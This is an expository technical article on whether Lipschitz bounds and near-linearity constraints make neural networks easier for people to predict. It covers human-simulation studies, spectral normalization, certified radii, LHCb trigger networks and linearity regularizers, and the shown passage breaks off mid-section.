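# Whether Lipschitz and near-linearity constraints make models easier for people to predict

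## What it means to predict a model, and what the two constraints say

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label or a score. Engineers fit the function to examples, and in a large neural network the resulting formula has so many terms that nobody can work out its behaviour by reading it. Engineers can impose two kinds of constraint on that behaviour, either during training or through the network's design. A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. A near-linearity constraint makes the model behave much like a straight-line formula around each input, so that a step twice as large in the same direction changes the output about twice as much. Researchers developed most of these constraints to protect models against tampering, and whether they also make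 models easier for people to predict is a separate question.

Predicting a model matters because a person who can do so knows when to rely on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a classifier's advice to decide which patients to place in a costly outpatient programme. Suppose the classifier always errs for young patients with low blood pressure and never errs otherwise. A doctor who has learned this can overrule it for those patients and accept its advice for everyone else. Knowing only its average accuracy would not let the doctor do either with confidence.

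Models with the same average accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on fog, while two of the six fail in patterns that no simple formula captures. A passenger can see how winding the road is and decide whether to trust the first system. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew a related distinction. If a model errs where people also err, handing control to it is not expected to make outcomes worse, but if it errs on inputs that people get right, human supervision is still useful.

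Today's general-purpose systems often err in the second way. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "jagged frontier", on which AI fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at others they find hard, so a person's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where it will fail. A jagged pattern can still be learnable. The paper gives the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, then bid for the chance to use it on tasks worth 50 cents each. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they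 were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that people mind odd errors more than others, though it measured willingness to rely on the tool rather than skill at predicting it.

### Simulation and failure detection

"Predicting a model" can mean several different tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

In **forward simulation**, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed this as a test of whether people understand a model. They specified that the person must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output", so if the model would reject a sound loan application, "reject" is the correct answer.

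In **counterfactual simulation**, a person must predict how a given change to the input will change the model's output. For example, if the model refused an applicant, the person might have to say whether it would still refuse her if she had half the debt. Doshi-Velez and Kim posed the reverse task, finding a change to the input that would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people predict the output for an input that had already been edited, which is easier to run on many examples. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) takes the same approach with language models that answer questions.

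**Failure detection** means identifying the inputs on which the model's output is wrong. Bansal and colleagues call the line between a model's right and wrong answers its error boundary, and they warn against confusing it with the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. Their experiment shows that a person can learn the error boundary without any skill at the task. Participants judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system named Marvin. The rule for defects was random, so participants could learn only when Marvin failed, for instance on small circles. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for overruling Marvin, so they gained on average from accepting only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Participants earned more when one combination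 of two features described all of Marvin's failures than when two such combinations were needed.

Forward simulation helps a person detect a model's failures only if they also know what the output should be. According to *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), models simple enough for a person to step through are attractive mainly because an expert can compare the model's logic with her own knowledge. The paper cites a model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Fewer asthmatic patients died because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but the model hadn't learned that reason. A doctor who could foresee the model's output would know at once that something was wrong, while a patient might not.

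### The baseline problem

Testing whether people can predict a model is hard because someone who knows the right answers can score well without ever having seen the model work. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs. A person who predicts the right answer every time scores 90%. Someone who has studied the model closely enough to also predict half of its errors scores 95%. The difference comes entirely from the 100 inputs the model gets wrong, so a test that includes few of them will not reveal it.

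Hase and Bansal designed their study around this difficulty. Their models classified film reviews with 81% accuracy and personal income records with 83%, so on a random sample, a participant who always gave the true label would have scored about the same. They therefore chose test items so that the model was right on half, which lowers that score to 50%. They also tested each person on the same items before and after showing explanations of the model's behaviour, and counted only the change in their score. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, Lage and colleagues had participants predict the recommendations of a system that had supposedly studied the diets and illnesses of aliens.

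Balancing the items does not remove the problem completely. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models in place of human participants and gave some of them only the task description and the class names. On several datasets these simulators still matched the model's output more than 70% of the time, although the model was wrong on half the items. Even a simulator that matched all of the model's correct outputs would need to match 40% of its errors to reach 70%. The simulators had no information about the model, so they must have made many of the same mistakes, presumably because the same inputs are hard for both to classify. Human participants could do the same. The safest comparison is with people who see the same items and know nothing about the model. Poché and colleagues also recommend over-sampling the model's errors.

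People can also take a shortcut on counterfactual tests by answering "no change" every time. Hase and Bansal blocked it by choosing edits that left the model's output unchanged in half of the cases on average. But if a Lipschitz constraint makes small edits less likely to alter the label, "no change" is a better guess about that model in ordinary use. A balanced test would hide this gain in predictability because it over-samples the edits that alter the label.

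### The Lipschitz constant and local linearity

The survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, gives the standard definition. A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs u and v,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖

The double bars denote size, so the left side is the distance between the outputs and the right side is K times the distance between the inputs. The **Lipschitz constant** is the smallest K for which this holds for all pairs of inputs, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. For a smooth function with a single output, it equals the greatest length of the gradient, which is the list of the function's slopes, one for each input feature.

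Two features of this definition matter to a human predictor. First, it describes the worst case, so a model that is flat almost everywhere but steep in one small region gets a large constant. Second, it depends on how distance is measured. If every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image has moved 0.01 when measured by the largest change to any single pixel, but 1 when measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares). A model with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1 may therefore change its output by as much as 1 in response to an edit that a viewer would barely notice. Engineers can limit the constant in several ways, including spectral normalization, which rescales the network's weights during training.

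**Local linearity** is about shape instead of steepness. Near an input x, a smooth function approximately follows a straight-line formula:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · d

Here d is a small change to the input and ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. The model is locally linear to the extent that the two sides agree throughout a neighbourhood of x. Some training methods penalize any disagreement.

The gradient belongs to a single point, however, and may be a bad guide a short distance away. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, prefer to fit a linear explanation g to the model over a whole neighbourhood N of chosen size, and they score the fit by its **neighbourhood fidelity**:

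F = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x′ drawn from N

A lower score is better, and zero means that the linear explanation reproduces the model exactly. The coefficients of g can differ from one input to the next, so a locally linear model need not be simple. Linearity alone also doesn't make a model easy to follow. Lipton doubts that linear models are intrinsically interpretable, because nobody can step through one with thousands of features in a reasonable time, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow.

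Research on both constraints grew largely out of the study of **adversarial examples**, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model err. The best-known cases are photographs that look untouched to a person but that an image classifier mislabels. A low Lipschitz constant helps because it limits how much any small change can alter the scores. Local linearity helps because, where the straight-line formula holds, the gradient reveals the most damaging small change, and a defender can train against it without a long search. The usual defence is **adversarial training**, in which engineers alter the training inputs by small worst-case changes and train the model to keep its predicted class the same. Researchers also rely heavily on the **saliency map**, a picture of how strongly each pixel affects the model's score, which they compute from the gradient. All of this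 work aims to keep outputs stable under attack. A person trying to predict the output needs more than stability, as a pair of very small models can show.

### A line and a zigzag

The line f(x) = 10x has a Lipschitz constant of 10, which is high if the aim is to keep outputs steady, but it is trivial to predict. A person who has seen that an input of 0.1 gives 1 and 0.2 gives 2 can work out every other output, and knows that adding 0.3 to any input adds 3 to the result.

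A zigzag that climbs with slope +1 from 0 to 0.1, falls with slope −1 back to 0, and repeats every 0.2 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a tenth of the line's. Its output always lies between 0 and 0.1, so a person who knows nothing else about it can guess 0.05 every time and never be off by more than 0.05. Changes in the output are harder to predict. Adding 0.1 to the input raises the output by 0.1 if the input started at 0, lowers it by 0.1 if it started at 0.1, and leaves it the same if it started at 0.05. To get the direction right, a person has to know where on the zigzag the input lies, to within a few hundredths. The gradient is little help, since it is +1 at 0.09 and −1 at 0.11.

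A Lipschitz bound limits how much a model's output can change for a given change in input, and linearity gives the direction of the change. Plumb and colleagues also separate the two properties, noting that a linear model with large coefficients has a large Lipschitz constant and a neighbourhood fidelity near zero. People often act on the direction. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has fitted its models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and passes the sum through a curve that always rises. Lipton observes that borrowers can raise their scores by requesting larger credit lines without spending more. They can do this without knowing how much their scores will rise.

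The zigzag also shows a weakness in neighbourhood fidelity as a measure. Over a neighbourhood several periods wide, the best straight line through the zigzag is nearly flat at 0.05, and the average squared gap is about 0.0008. This score is excellent because the output hardly varies, even though the line captures almost none of the zigzag's movement. Fidelity scores are therefore comparable only between models whose outputs vary on a similar scale.

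A small Lipschitz constant can also be misleading for class labels, because the function with the smaller constant can have a label that changes far more often. Suppose the zigzag, which has the smaller constant, is labeled "high" when its output is above 0.05 and "low" otherwise. Its label flips at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, ten times between 0 and 1. If the line's threshold is 5, its label flips only once over the same range, at 0.5.

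How far an input can move without risk of changing its label depends on the Lipschitz constant relative to the **margin**, the gap between a classifier's highest and second-highest scores. A threshold rule is a classifier with two scores, one of which is fixed at the threshold, so its margin is the distance between the output and the threshold. The output can move by at most K times the distance the input moves, so the label cannot change until the input has moved at least the margin divided by K. This safe distance is 5 / 10 = 0.5 for the line at x = 0, and 0.05 / 1 = 0.05 for the zigzag at its peak, where its margin is greatest. (If both scores vary, each with constant K, the gap can close twice as fast and the safe distance halves.) Dividing the line's output and threshold by 100 would cut its Lipschitz constant from 10 to 0.1 without changing any labels, so a person can't tell how steady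 a classifier's labels are from its constant without also knowing its margins.

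## How a Lipschitz bound is built into a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights, then applies a fixed non-linear function called the activation. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Luo and colleagues explain that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of such a network is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Engineers instead limit the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiply these limits to get a bound for the whole network.

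### Spectral normalization and the product rule

If one function stretches distances by at most 3 and the next stretches them by at most 2, the two in sequence stretch them by at most 6. ReLU never stretches a distance, so its factor is 1. A matrix W stretches a vector by at most its **spectral norm**, σ(W). For a network f with m layers, this gives

Lipschitz constant of f ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₘ)

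**Spectral normalization** holds every factor on the right at about 1. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced it to stabilize the training of image generators. Such a generator learns by trying to fool a second network, the discriminator, which tells real images from generated ones, and training often failed when the discriminator's output changed too sharply. Their procedure repeats three steps throughout training:

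1. Estimate σ(W) by power iteration. Each matrix has a companion vector u, which starts out random. Compute Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1 to get v, then compute Wv and rescale it to length 1 to get a new u. The estimate is uᵀWv.
2. Divide the matrix by the estimate.
3. Run the network with the divided matrix, adjust W to reduce the error, and keep u for the next round.

Power iteration works because each multiplication enlarges the part of the vector along the direction the matrix stretches most more than it enlarges the rest. Take the matrix diag(2, 0.1), which doubles the first coordinate and cuts the second to a tenth. If u starts with two equal coordinates, one round gives an estimate of 1.998, and the true value is 2. Convergence is slower when the matrix stretches two directions almost equally. Miyato and colleagues still found one round per training step sufficient, because the weights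 barely change between steps and each step starts from the previous step's u. The estimate can't exceed the true norm, so dividing by it tends to leave the matrix with a norm slightly above 1. In their experiments most layers stayed between 1 and 1.05. Seven layers at 1.05 multiply to 1.41, so the bound of 1 on the whole network is approximate.

The original method has a larger gap for convolutional layers, which most image networks use. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. Miyato and colleagues flattened each kernel into a matrix and normalized it, which limits the response to a single patch of the image. But patches overlap, so one pixel affects several outputs. For example, a 3×3 kernel whose nine weights are all 1/3 has a spectral norm of exactly 1 when flattened into a row, so normalization doesn't change it. But sliding this kernel across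 a uniformly grey image triples the brightness everywhere except at the edges, so the layer's true norm is close to 3.

Miyato and colleagues note that the true norm depends on how the kernel moves and differs from the norm they compute by at most a fixed factor. Their smaller discriminator has four 3×3 layers, each with a factor of up to 3, and three 4×4 layers that move two pixels at a time, each with a factor of up to 2. These factors multiply across layers, so the strict bound for the whole network is 648 instead of 1. More accurate algorithms exist, but Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) observe in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* that engineers often use shortcuts for speed.

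### How loose the product can be

Even with exact norms, the product can be far above the true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose one layer is diag(2, 0.1) and the next is diag(0.1, 2). Each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. But together the layers multiply each coordinate by 2 and by 0.1, so the true constant is 0.2, a twentieth of the bound. Spectral normalization would turn the layers into diag(1, 0.05) and diag(0.05, 1), with a bound of 1 and a true constant of 0.05. The network's output would then change at only a twentieth of the rate the bound allows.

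The gap between the product bound and the true constant tends to grow with depth. Luo and colleagues report a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman showing that, if the layers' most-stretched directions are unrelated, the product overstates the constant by a factor of about π at every join between layers. For ten layers that is π⁹, or roughly 30,000. These directions are not independent in trained networks, so the figure is only a guide. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so a block can stretch distances by 1 plus the factor of its inner layers. If that inner factor is 1, fifty blocks in a row have a product bound of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, which is too loose to help anyone predict the output.

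Tighter bounds take more computation. LipSDP computes a bound by solving a convex optimization problem over all the layers together. LipMIP uses integer programming to find the exact constant of a ReLU network over a limited region, but only for small networks. Sampling the slopes around an input takes much less computation and often gives an estimate close to the true constant, but it doesn't guarantee a bound because the steepest spot may lie between the samples.

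### Stricter constructions and softer penalties

Orthogonal layers avoid the mismatch between neighbouring layers. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so it has no weak directions, and any sequence of such matrices has a constant of exactly 1. Engineers can build one from an unconstrained square matrix W with the Cayley transform. They form A = W − Wᵀ and then

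Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Q is orthogonal whatever W is, so training can adjust W freely. Luo and colleagues describe how Trockman and Kolter extended this to convolutions: a Fourier transform turns the sliding kernel into ordinary matrix multiplications, and the Cayley transform makes each of those orthogonal. The result is a strict bound for the layer, which flattening the kernel doesn't give.

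ReLU would undo part of this work, because it replaces every negative number with zero. It turns (3, −2) into (3, 0), so small changes to the second number have no effect. The **GroupSort** activation splits the list into small groups and sorts each one, so (3, −2) becomes (−2, 3). Sorting keeps every number and never moves two lists further apart. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed it after showing that a network with constrained norms must preserve the length of its gradient at every layer to remain expressive. Combining orthogonal matrices with GroupSort is a common way to build a 1-Lipschitz network whose output can change as fast as the bound allows.

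A drawback of keeping every direction at full strength is that some may carry nothing useful. Miyato and colleagues compared spectral normalization with a penalty that pushes weight matrices toward orthogonality. As they widened the discriminator's last layer, image quality fell with the penalty but not with spectral normalization. They suspect the penalty forced the network to use features it would otherwise have dropped.

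Softer methods add a term to the training error, so that training balances smoothness against fit. Yoshida and Miyato penalize the sum of the squared spectral norms, which discourages large norms without fixing them at any value. A **gradient penalty** acts on the actual slope of the whole network, so it avoids the looseness of the product rule. At a sample of inputs, training computes the length of the gradient, ‖∇f‖, and adds a multiple of (‖∇f‖ − 1)² to the error. The penalty requires an extra pass through the network and doesn't directly constrain the slope at inputs outside the sample.

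Rosca and colleagues showed the difference on a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons of points. They divided the plane into small neighbourhoods and searched each one for the network's steepest change. The gradient penalty had its strongest effect around the training data, while spectral normalization smoothed the network everywhere. With a bound of 1, the spectrally normalized network fitted the half-moons poorly. It fitted them much better when they raised the bound to 10 or kept it at 1 and rescaled the data, so the effect of a given bound depends on the scale of the inputs. A gradient penalty may therefore reduce accuracy less, but it doesn't assure a person of how the network will behave on inputs unlike the training data, where people most need help predicting it.

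### Bounds on single features, and the LHCb trigger

Euclidean distance mixes all the features together, and a person who wants to know what one feature does may prefer a bound on each. Adding up the absolute changes gives one:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · (|x₁ − x₁′| + |x₂ − x₂′| + … )

This holds exactly when the slope in each feature stays between −K and K. If K is 2 and one feature rises by 0.1, the score changes by at most 0.2.

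*Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicists at LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, build this kind of bound into their networks. In the first layer they cap each weight separately. In every later layer they cap the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each node, so a node can change by no more than that cap times the largest change among the nodes that feed it. GroupSort does not increase the bound, so K is the product of the caps. They also rescale each input so that most of its values fall between 0 and 1, which means the single K sets a different limit for each feature in its original units.

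A small addition makes the score monotonic, meaning that it never falls when a chosen feature rises. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, start with a bounded network g and add a direct connection from the chosen features to the output:

f(x) = g(x) + K · (sum of the chosen features)

The slope of g in each feature is between −K and K, so adding K puts it between 0 and 2K. This turns the zigzag described earlier, whose slope alternates between +1 and −1, into a staircase that alternately climbs with slope 2 and runs flat. A person still can't tell how much a small increase in a feature will raise the output, but knows that it won't lower it. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the method adds almost no computation, and its guarantee is stronger than that of models that are only penalized for sloping the wrong way.

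LHCb needs such networks for its trigger, the system that decides in real time which particle collisions to record. It keeps roughly 100,000 of the about 30 million collisions it receives each second, and the rest are permanently lost. One part, the topological trigger, looks for particles that contain a beauty quark, which typically fly about a centimetre before they decay. For Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022, monotonic Lipschitz networks replaced the decision trees in this part. A network's score must rise with the particles' momentum across the beam and with a measure of how clearly their tracks miss the collision point. According to the *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), the networks also perform better than the trees.

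In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, Delaney, Schulte and colleagues matched the bound to the detector's resolution, so that ordinary measurement error could not shift the score much. They added monotonicity to keep unusual particles that no training example resembled. On simulated decays of a kind left out of training, their network kept more of the particles that had flown furthest than an unconstrained network of the same size did, and about as many of the others. Its success rate still dipped at the longest distances. Only some of the features were monotonic, and the others could look like background.

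That dip points to a limit on what a person can infer from monotonicity. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, stress that monotonicity holds for one feature with all the others fixed. Physicists expect the score to rise with a particle's lifetime, but the network never receives the lifetime, and the features that stand in for it change together. A physicist therefore can't infer from the monotonic features that longer-lived particles will always score higher. In Run 3 about five visible collisions happen at once, and tracks from separate collisions can combine into a false particle that seems to live very long. Training on such cases led the network to give lower scores to candidates with long lifetimes. For one simulated decay, the share of two-track candidates it kept fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each extra picosecond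 beyond four. Penalizing the link between score and lifetime reduced the fall to about 1.1 points.

Casais Vidal and colleagues tested the effect of the bound in two small networks that recognize muons and electrons. They compared each with an otherwise identical network whose bound was too large to matter, and distorted the simulated detector. The pairs performed identically under normal conditions, and small distortions hardly affected either network. When they moved two muon stations 20 mm in opposite directions, far more than they expect in practice, the bounded network still recognized 83% of muons and the unbounded one 75%. When they spread electron signals 30% wider, the figures were 81% and 76%. A tighter bound would have helped more under heavy distortion but worsened performance under normal conditions. The bound made the networks modestly more robust to distortion, but the comparison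 did not test whether it made their scores easier for physicists to predict.

### The certified radius

For a classifier, a Lipschitz bound and a margin together give a **certified radius**. Let L be a bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of all the class scores taken together as one list. An input change of length r can then move the list by at most L · r. In the worst case the top score falls and a rival's rises by the same amount, a. The margin then shrinks by 2a, while the list of scores moves by √(a² + a²) = √2 · a. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2 times the movement of the list, or √2 · L · r. The predicted class can't change while this is smaller than the margin, so

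certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5 / √2, or about 0.35. The factor is √2 because the two scores share one Euclidean limit, so they can't both change by the full amount. If each score had its own separate limit, the factor would be 2. Luo and colleagues give the general rule for other measures of distance, in which the factor is 2 when distance means the largest single change and 1 when it means the sum of the changes.

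A loose bound gives a smaller certified radius, but the guarantee still holds. If the two diagonal layers above produced the scores and the margin were 0.5, the product bound of 4 would give a certified radius of 0.09, while the true constant of 0.2 would give 1.77. Within the certified radius, the predicted class stays the same, whether or not it is correct. Beyond it, the class may or may not change. To train for larger radii, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · c · L to the score of every incorrect class during training, where c is the radius they want. The correct class must then lead by that much for the prediction to count as correct.

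### Why attention has no global bound

Bounding each layer in turn fails for the standard transformer, the design behind today's large language models, because its central component, dot-product attention, has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. Attention updates each token (a piece of text, represented as a list of numbers) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of one token with another, so attention multiplies the input by itself.

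In a simplified case of attention, each token is a single number, every learned weight is 1, and the attention from token x₁ to token xⱼ is proportional to exp(x₁ · xⱼ). Suppose x₁ is 0 and the two other tokens are s and −s. All three receive equal attention, so the output, their weighted average, is 0. A slight increase in x₁ shifts attention from −s to s, and the output rises (2s² + 1)/3 times as fast as x₁. That slope is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10, and 6,667 when s is 100. It grows without limit as s increases, so no single Lipschitz constant covers every input.

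Attention does have a finite bound if the inputs stay within a fixed size, but Luo and colleagues show that known bounds grow with both that size and the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues replaced the product with the squared distance between tokens, so distant tokens get almost no weight and have little effect on the average. The bound then no longer depends on the size of the inputs, but it still grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n · log n. LipsFormer instead rescales the vectors to a fixed length before comparing them. It also replaces layer normalization, a standard component that divides by the spread of its inputs and so becomes arbitrarily steep as the spread nears zero. LipsFormer's attention bound can still grow as n². JaSMin keeps the usual design and penalizes steep attention weights during training. Luo and colleagues consider controlling Lipschitz constants in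 transformers an open problem.

### Distance in the norm and distance to the eye

Every guarantee here uses a norm that the engineer chose, and distance in that norm can differ greatly from distance as a person judges it. The barely visible edit to a 10,000-pixel image described earlier has a Euclidean length of 1, well outside a certified radius of 0.35. A change that matters can also lie inside the radius. If a faint speck on a medical scan darkens four pixels by 0.15 each, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the image moves by only 0.3. The classifier's label therefore can't change, even if the speck is what a doctor is looking for.

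Rosca and colleagues write that Euclidean distance is notorious for being a poor measure of how natural images differ, and that a network that is too smooth under the wrong measure ignores changes that matter to the task. They propose measuring distance between learned features instead of pixels, so that images with similar content count as close. A bound based on that distance might suit the task better, but a person could use it only if they knew which images have similar learned features. The LHCb networks mostly avoid this problem because their inputs are a handful of physical quantities, and a physicist knows what a small change in each one means.

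## How networks are trained to be nearly linear

Researchers train networks to follow a straight-line formula around each input so that the direction of a change in the output is predictable, as well as its size. The methods differ in whether they make the model's output or only its training error nearly linear, and in how far from the input the formula must hold. That distance matters a great deal to a person, because they can't use a formula that holds only for imperceptible changes to predict the effect of halving an applicant's debt.

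### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

ReLU networks are already exactly linear in pieces. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) use the term activation pattern for the record of which neurons are on (passing their number through) and which are off (outputting zero) at a given input. While the pattern stays the same, the network's multiplications and additions combine into one linear formula. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and beyond each side a different formula usually applies. The zigzag described earlier is also linear in pieces, each 0.1 long.

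Lee and colleagues calculate how far an input is from the nearest side. Let z be the number that enters a neuron's ReLU and ∇z its gradient with respect to the input. Then

radius of the linear piece = the smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all neurons

For example, a neuron with z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has z = 2 at the input (1, 1). The gradient of z has length 5, so the nearest point where the neuron switches off is 2/5 = 0.4 away. If no other neuron switches sooner, the formula at (1, 1) is exact for every change to the input shorter than 0.4.

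A piece ends when a single neuron switches, so the radius tends to be tiny in a network with many thousands of neurons. Changing an applicant's income by a realistic amount may cross many pieces, and the formula at the end may look nothing like the one at the start. To enlarge the pieces, Lee and colleagues reward a larger radius around each training input, using a smoothed version of the radius because the exact one is hard to train on. They stress that this differs from protecting a model against attack, since a gradient can be stable and still be large.

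The most obvious penalty, on the curvature of the network's output, doesn't work for ReLU networks. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes, and a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, within which the gradient is constant. The network bends only where the pieces meet, so the penalty is zero at almost every input, however jagged the network is. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) avoids this by replacing ReLU with GELU, a similar activation without the sharp corner.

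### Coefficients that vary with the input

A linear model is easy to read because each feature has a fixed coefficient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep this form but let a neural network choose the coefficients afresh for each input:

f(x) = θ(x) · h(x)

Here h(x) is a short list of features, or of concepts that the network learns, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit. The network returns the coefficients θ(x) with every output as its explanation.

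Without a further constraint, the coefficients can be badly misleading. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct output is x₁ + 3x₂. At the input (2, 4) this is 14, which a network can produce with the coefficients 1 and 3, but also with 7 and 0, since 7 × 2 = 14. It could use wrong coefficients in this way at almost every other input and still always give the correct output. A person who read the coefficients 7 and 0 would expect the output to rise by 7 when x₁ rises by 1, and to stay the same when x₂ changes. It would actually rise by 1 when x₁ rises by 1, and by 3 when x₂ does.

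Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prevent this by penalizing any gap between the coefficients and the model's true gradient. When h(x) is simply the input, the penalty is

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

The gradient in the example is (1, 3), so the coefficients 7 and 0 give a penalty of √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7. The gradient of θ(x) · x is θ(x) plus a term that reflects how the coefficients change with the input, so the penalty is small only when that term is small. For learned concepts, the method multiplies θ(x) by the concepts' slopes before comparing it with the gradient. Training adds λ times the penalty to the ordinary error. A larger λ gives steadier coefficients but can lower accuracy.

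Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the result by searching the neighbourhood of each input for the largest ratio of coefficient change to input change, which is a local Lipschitz constant for the explanation rather than the output. The ratio was much lower for self-explaining networks than for LIME, a popular method that explains a finished model by fitting a linear formula to its outputs near an input. In one example from a criminal-risk dataset, the penalty made the explanations for two people who differed only in recorded race more consistent. However, the test only compares explanations with one another. Steady coefficients can still poorly predict how the output changes when an input changes substantially, and the penalty constrains them only at the training inputs.

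### Straightening the loss

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, wanted to make adversarial training faster. Finding the most damaging change to an image takes many steps, and each requires a pass through the network. If engineers cut the search to one or two steps, training can produce a loss surface so jagged that the short search misses damaging changes. The network then looks robust, but a longer search can still find them.

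Their local linearity regularizer penalizes this jaggedness. It works on the loss ℓ, the training error for a single input, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. They measure the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + d) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x) · d|

The maximum covers every change d that moves no pixel value by more than ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, ε was 8 for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and mostly 4 for the larger ones of ImageNet. Adversarial training with a one-step or two-step search left γ at around 10, while four or more steps brought it down to around 0.1. The regularizer reduces γ directly. Training minimizes

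ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |∇ℓ(x) · d*|

where d* is the change at which the gap is largest. A nearly straight surface is easy to search, so two steps were enough for ImageNet at the smaller ε, where ordinary adversarial training used 30.

A network's loss can be nearly linear in its input even when its output is not. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. If m varies between 5 and 10, the loss varies only between 0.007 and 0.00005, so m could zigzag over that range with almost no penalty in training. This would hinder someone trying to predict m, but not someone who only had to name the predicted class.

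Making the loss more linear also tends to flatten it, because a loss can't fall below zero. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.05, which corresponds to a 95% probability for the correct class, and is exactly linear throughout the neighbourhood. If some change raised the loss by more than 0.05, the opposite change would push it below zero. The loss therefore never exceeds 0.10 there, and the probability stays above 90%. Qin and colleagues derive related bounds for two common losses. They found that penalizing γ alone was enough to produce robust networks, although the third term helped on ImageNet. For a person predicting the model, the regularizer acts much like a local Lipschitz constraint. It makes "no change" a safer guess after a small edit to a correctly classified image, but gives little help in predicting which way a score will move.

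Later work used the same idea to make one-step adversarial training reliable. Such training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness suddenly collapses within a single pass through the data. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes the linearity gap to prevent this collapse. But *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found with a simple network that avoiding the collapse does not require high local linearity, so a network's resistance to attack is weak evidence that it is locally linear.

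### Lowering the curvature of each layer

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, tried to reduce curvature without also forcing the gradient to be small. The usual measure of curvature is the size of the Hessian, ∇²f, which is the table of a function's second derivatives. Halving a function's output halves its Hessian without making it any straighter, so they divide by the length of the gradient:

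C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + a small constant)

Here f is the loss, as in the work of Qin and colleagues. The normalized curvature C indicates how quickly the straight-line approximation loses accuracy as the step gets longer. For a short step of length r, the error is at most about C · r / 2 times the largest change the gradient predicts for any step of that length. If C is 10, the error for a step of length 0.1 can be up to about half of that largest change.

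Computing the Hessian during training is expensive. Srinivas and colleagues instead derive a bound from the layers, in which each layer's own curvature counts in proportion to the slopes of the layers before it. The matrices in a network don't bend anything, so the curvature comes from the activations, and spectral normalization keeps the slopes in check. Low curvature therefore depends partly on Lipschitz control. For the activation they use a centred softplus:

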